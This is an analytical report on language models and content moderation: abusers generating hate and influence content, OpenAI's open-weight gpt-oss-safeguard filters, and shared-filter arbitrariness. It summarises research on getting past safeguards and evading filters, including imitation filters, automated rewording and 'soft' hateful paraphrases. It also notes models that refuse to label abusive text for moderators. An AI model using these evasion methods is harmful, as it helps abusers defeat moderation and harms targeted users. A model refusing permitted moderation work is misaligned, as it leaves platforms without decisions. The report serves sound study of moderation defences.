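OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal language model that checks content in the company's products. It is too slow to check everything, so smaller, faster filters select the content it reviews. It sometimes runs in the background so that users don't have to wait, and OpenAI can still step in if it finds something unsafe. In some recent product launches, this kind of checking took up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing power, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight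 Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

### How abusers use the models

Language models let spammers, harassers and influence operators write large numbers of varied messages. The variety matters because a platform can easily recognise a thousand copies of the same message. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case in which bots using a model trained on posts from the message board 4chan wrote 15,000 posts there in a day, about a tenth of everything posted. Shen and colleagues also found a custom version of ChatGPT in OpenAI's store that was named "Hate" and offered to write a Facebook post.

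Influence operators often need only content that looks harmless. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models to write comments and articles, translate them and invent details for fake accounts. A campaign volunteer could ask for the same political comment in the same words, so a provider has little reason to refuse the request.

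Providers' models do refuse to write open hate, and more reliably than before. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the earlier study with nine models. They collected 1,836 responses from each, including some to prompts that tried to get round the safeguards in ways that had worked before. GPT-3.5 wrote 455 hateful texts, down from 1,079 in the earlier study. GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and the open-weight GPT-OSS wrote none. Mistral-Instruct, another open-weight model, wrote 1,253.

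A harasser who wants a model to write slurs will probably choose one with weak safeguards, which may not be the model the platform's filter uses. The harasser and the filter are more likely to use the same model when the post is polite on the surface. In its announcements, Meta doesn't name the models it uses, so outsiders can't tell how often posts and filters on Facebook share a model.

### Hidden and published filters

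A hidden filter runs on a platform's or provider's machines, so an abuser can learn how it works only by posting or sending it requests, which the operator can count, limit and investigate. A published filter is an open-weight model, so an abuser can run it on their own machine and test any number of posts without the operator having a record of it.

In October 2025, OpenAI published two such filters, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Most older filters learn one fixed set of rules from thousands of labelled examples, but these models read the platform's written policy, reason about whether a post breaks it, and return a label with their reasoning. A platform can change its rules by editing the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the approach for platforms that have too few examples to train a good filter for each risk, and for subtle cases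 where a well-explained label matters more than speed.

OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it was right for every policy.

| Model | Right on every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (not published) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the model OpenAI started from | 32.5% |

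These scores understate how often the models judge a single policy correctly. With five policies, for example, a model that judged each one correctly 86% of the time would be right on all five only 47% of the time, if its mistakes were independent. On a public test based on requests to a chatbot, GPT-5 did slightly better than both published filters. OpenAI acknowledges that the published filters need too much computing to check everything on a large platform, and that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat them.

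The main argument for publishing filter models is that small platforms can have a decent filter without building one. TechInformed reports that the smaller model fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI developed the models with ROOST, a $27 million nonprofit that it formed with Google, Discord and Roblox to build shared safety tools. A platform that runs its own copy also keeps its users' posts private and does not need a provider's permission. Researchers can also test a published filter for bias without permission.

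The argument against publishing a filter model is that abusers get it too. Tan and colleagues' phishing experiment showed that practising on the same model can make evasion much easier. But gpt-oss-safeguard is only part of a platform's defences. To match the platform's filter, an abuser also needs the policy the platform gave the model, which may be more detailed than the platform's public rules. The platform can also consider an account's age, how fast it posts and who reports it, and rewording a post changes none of these.

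Hiding a filter protects it less than one might expect. Becker and colleagues trained imitations of two hidden filters, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's moderation filter, and the imitations agreed with the originals on 92% to 95% of texts. Shen and colleagues found that working on an imitation made evasion 13 to 21 times faster. Limits on requests still slow abusers down. Most of the automatic methods in the replication needed more than 100 attempts per text, so Perspective's free limit of one request a second would allow one account at most about 860 altered texts a day. That would hinder a spammer but hardly affect a harasser with a single target.

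A small platform that would otherwise have no filter is clearly better off with a published one, because abusers then have to make some effort. A large platform has more to lose from abusers privately testing posts against a published filter, and it can afford to build its own. OpenAI's choice fits this reasoning, since it published the weaker filters and did not release Safety Reasoner, which scored higher on its internal test.

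### Does model-written abuse pass more easily?

*HateBench* tested whether filters can recognise hate that models write. Shen and colleagues had six models produce texts about 34 identity groups. After three hate speech specialists labelled the results, 7,838 texts remained, 3,641 of them hateful. Becker and colleagues later ran nine filters on the same texts, and most of those filters on a separate collection of human posts. The table gives some of the filters' F1 scores. A perfect F1 score is 1, and a filter scores high only if it finds most of the hateful texts and is usually right when it flags a text.

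| Filter | Written by GPT-3.5 | Written by GPT-4 | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's omni-Moderation | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Google's Perspective | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| TweetHate (open) | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Detoxify Unbiased (open) | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

All four filters did worst, or nearly worst, on human writing. This doesn't show that models are bad at evading filters, because nobody asked them to try. The models were answering simple requests, while the human posts came from real social media and had been labelled by other people.

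The low scores on GPT-4's texts come at least partly from false alarms, which do not help hateful posts get through. Shen and colleagues found that 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts contained swearing, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5. Perspective misclassified many of the texts with swearing as hate, and its accuracy on harmless texts fell from 81.5% for GPT-3.5 to 46.3% for GPT-4.

The scores don't suggest that a filter is especially good or bad at judging text from its own provider's models. OpenAI's and Google's filters both did very well on GPT-3.5's texts and poorly on GPT-4's.

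Deliberate rewording is far more effective. Becker and colleagues took hateful texts that the filters had caught and altered them automatically. Even the weakest method got 67% of a fresh sample past OpenAI's current filter. In a check of about ten of the successful texts, people judged 80% to be as hateful as before, so very roughly half of the texts got through and were still as hateful. A small language model paraphrasing the texts needed only 16 attempts on average, but it was generally less successful than simpler edits and often lost the original message. Of ten paraphrases that got past Perspective, four were no longer hateful. A more capable model might do better.

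Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) used newer models in *SoftHateBench* to turn 4,745 hateful posts written by people into texts that sound reasonable but lead the reader to the same hostile conclusion. They made three versions of each: a calm argument, one that refers to the target group only indirectly, and one that only hints at hostility. Twelve filters and language models then judged the texts.

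| Share judged hateful | Original human post | Calm argument | Indirect target | Hinted hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0% | 35.7% | 18.4% | 24.6% |

The study's design exaggerates this large fall. Su and colleagues kept only texts that had passed a safety filter, which removed many that would have been easy to catch. Three trained annotators found a hostile message in only 85% of the calm arguments and 64% of the hints, so a perfect filter would have flagged only about 64% of the hints. The average system caught at most a third of the hints it should have flagged.

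Su and colleagues did not measure false alarms in this test, so a system could have scored 100% by calling everything hateful. The small Gemma3-4B did better than GPT-5-mini on the first two kinds of rewritten text, but it may just flag more text, whether or not it is hateful.

DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the indirect and hinted versions, so its low scores could mean that models miss their own rewording. The evidence is mixed. On the indirect versions, it kept only 22% of its detection rate on the original posts, compared with 43% for the average system. On the hinted versions, it kept 30%, slightly more than the average of 28%. A proper test would have GPT-5-mini rewrite the same posts and check whether it then missed more than DeepSeek-V3.1.

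The models may fail because they don't infer a text's unstated conclusion. When Su and colleagues supplied the missing step of the argument, Qwen3-4B's detection rate on the hints rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. But that step largely gives away the answer, and a harasser wouldn't include it.

### When the model refuses to judge

A moderator who asks a model about abusive text has to include that text in the request. A hosted model's safeguards may block the request because it contains abuse, as they did with security teams' attack code and some of the scam texts from Reddit.

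Refusals seem to be rarer with hate speech than with those scam texts, though none of these experiments measured them directly. Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to label texts and counted the answers that were not one of the permitted labels. The model gave 29 such answers for the 7,838 original texts (0.4%) and 124 for the 16,524 new responses (0.8%). Of the 124 responses that received such answers, 70 (56%) were hateful, compared with 31% of all the new responses. This is consistent with the model sometimes refusing to label hateful material, but some of the answers may just have been badly formatted.

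Even a low refusal rate matters on a large platform. If a model refuses to judge 0.5% of a million posts a day, 5,000 posts a day are left without a decision. If the platform publishes them all, it lets through some of the worst abuse, which the model refused to judge because it was so severe. Removing them all would also delete posts by victims who quote the abuse they received. People could review the posts, but Meta, for one, is reducing its use of outside reviewers. A dedicated filter that returns only a score avoids the problem because it cannot refuse.

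### One wrongful removal, repeated everywhere

Shared filters can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman discuss this kind of harm, mainly in hiring, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer does not usually wrong an applicant, who can apply elsewhere. But if every employer uses the same algorithm, the same arbitrary quirk shuts the applicant out everywhere, and nobody can justify it.

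The argument also applies to speech. Suppose people publish 100,000 harmless posts on each of five platforms, and each platform's filter wrongly removes 2% of them.

| | One shared filter | Five unrelated filters |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals in total | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Posts removed from at least one platform | 2,000 | about 9,600 |
| Posts removed from all five | 2,000 | almost none |

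The shared filter affects far fewer posts, but it removes them from all five platforms. Whether that is worse depends on how much harm a removal does. Losing one of five copies of a holiday photo hardly matters, but a warning about police violence that is removed everywhere may never reach its readers. A provider that runs the filter for all five platforms can correct a mistake on all of them at once, but if each platform runs its own copy of a published filter, the author has to appeal to all five.

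In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same small language model 40 times to recognise toxic text, changing only the random seed, which determines some of the starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a popular public filter. For about 30% of texts, at least two of these versions disagreed. On one large dataset, the figure was 38% for statements about race and 20% for misogynistic or misandrist statements.

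The 30% is the share of texts on which at least one of the 35 versions differed from the others, so the chance that any one version gives a typical text a different verdict can be much lower. If each version independently departed from the usual verdict on 1% of texts, at least one would do so on about 30% of them. Gomez and colleagues also measured how often pairs of versions disagree, and considered that rate high too. Their datasets were mostly collections of difficult cases, so disagreement would probably be rarer on everyday posts. Still, the versions sometimes disagreed about texts on which all the human annotators had agreed.

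A platform normally trains only one version of its moderation model, so it never learns which decisions would have been different with another random seed. If many platforms adopt that version, they all make the same arbitrary decisions.

Filters from different companies can also fail the same people. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), which Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) summarises, examined nine commercial models for text, images and speech. The models in each competing group were all correct or all incorrect more often than chance would produce. When one model improved, it mostly helped people whom the other models already served well. The data date from 2020 to 2022 and do not come from moderation, but Becker and colleagues found something similar in hate speech filters. Eight of the nine they tested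 wrongly flagged many harmless texts about gay people. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about them and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, some of which expressed pride in being gay. The problem did not appear with the original study's thresholds, so a platform could reduce it by choosing its threshold carefully.

Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to decisions, so that nobody is shut out everywhere. Gomez and colleagues would probably object to this in moderation, because they compare a filter that depends on its random seed to a judge who flips a coin, and regard such decisions as a violation of procedural justice. Adding randomness would spread the harm more evenly, but it wouldn't give the author of a deleted post a better reason for the deletion. It would be better for a platform to train several versions of its filter and have a person review the posts they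 classify differently. This would be expensive if the versions differed on close to 30% of posts.

Filters that apply a written policy also reduce the problem, because two platforms can use gpt-oss-safeguard with different rules. A post that one removes may be allowed on the other. Both platforms would still share the model's misreadings, such as mistaking a joke between friends for a threat.

### A dispute that no patch can end

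A platform can use the same model as an abuser to look for hostile posts that its filter misses, then retrain the filter to catch them. But the retrained filter will also catch some posts whose authors meant no harm, and those authors have a legitimate complaint. Patching a software flaw doesn't create this conflict, because no honest user wants the flaw back.

People also disagree about which posts are harmful. In *SoftHateBench*, the annotators' agreement that a text was hostile fell as the texts became subtler. Politics was among the hardest subjects for the models because political hostility is often phrased as a policy proposal that resembles ordinary debate. GPT-5-mini disagreed with the human labels in the original *HateBench* collection 1,066 times, and in 748 of those cases it called a text hateful that people had called harmless. Making the model more lenient would reduce removals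 of such texts but let more of the disputed hate through.

A more capable model can't settle disputes in moderation the way it can in cybersecurity. It can prove that a security flaw exists by demonstrating an attack, but when it calls a post hateful, it can only give reasons, which the post's author may reject. Meta's figure of 10% more violations found likewise depends on Meta's own definition of a violation.

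Someone therefore has to decide whose judgement counts. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, wants independent checks on the new systems. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), its co-chairs welcome the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and less harm to human reviewers, but worry about language models "effectively deciding what speech should stay". They want Meta to publish its test results and audit how the systems perform in practice. In October, the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research to produce guidance for the whole industry. Common principles would help users challenge decisions, provided that platforms do not all use the same model to interpret them.
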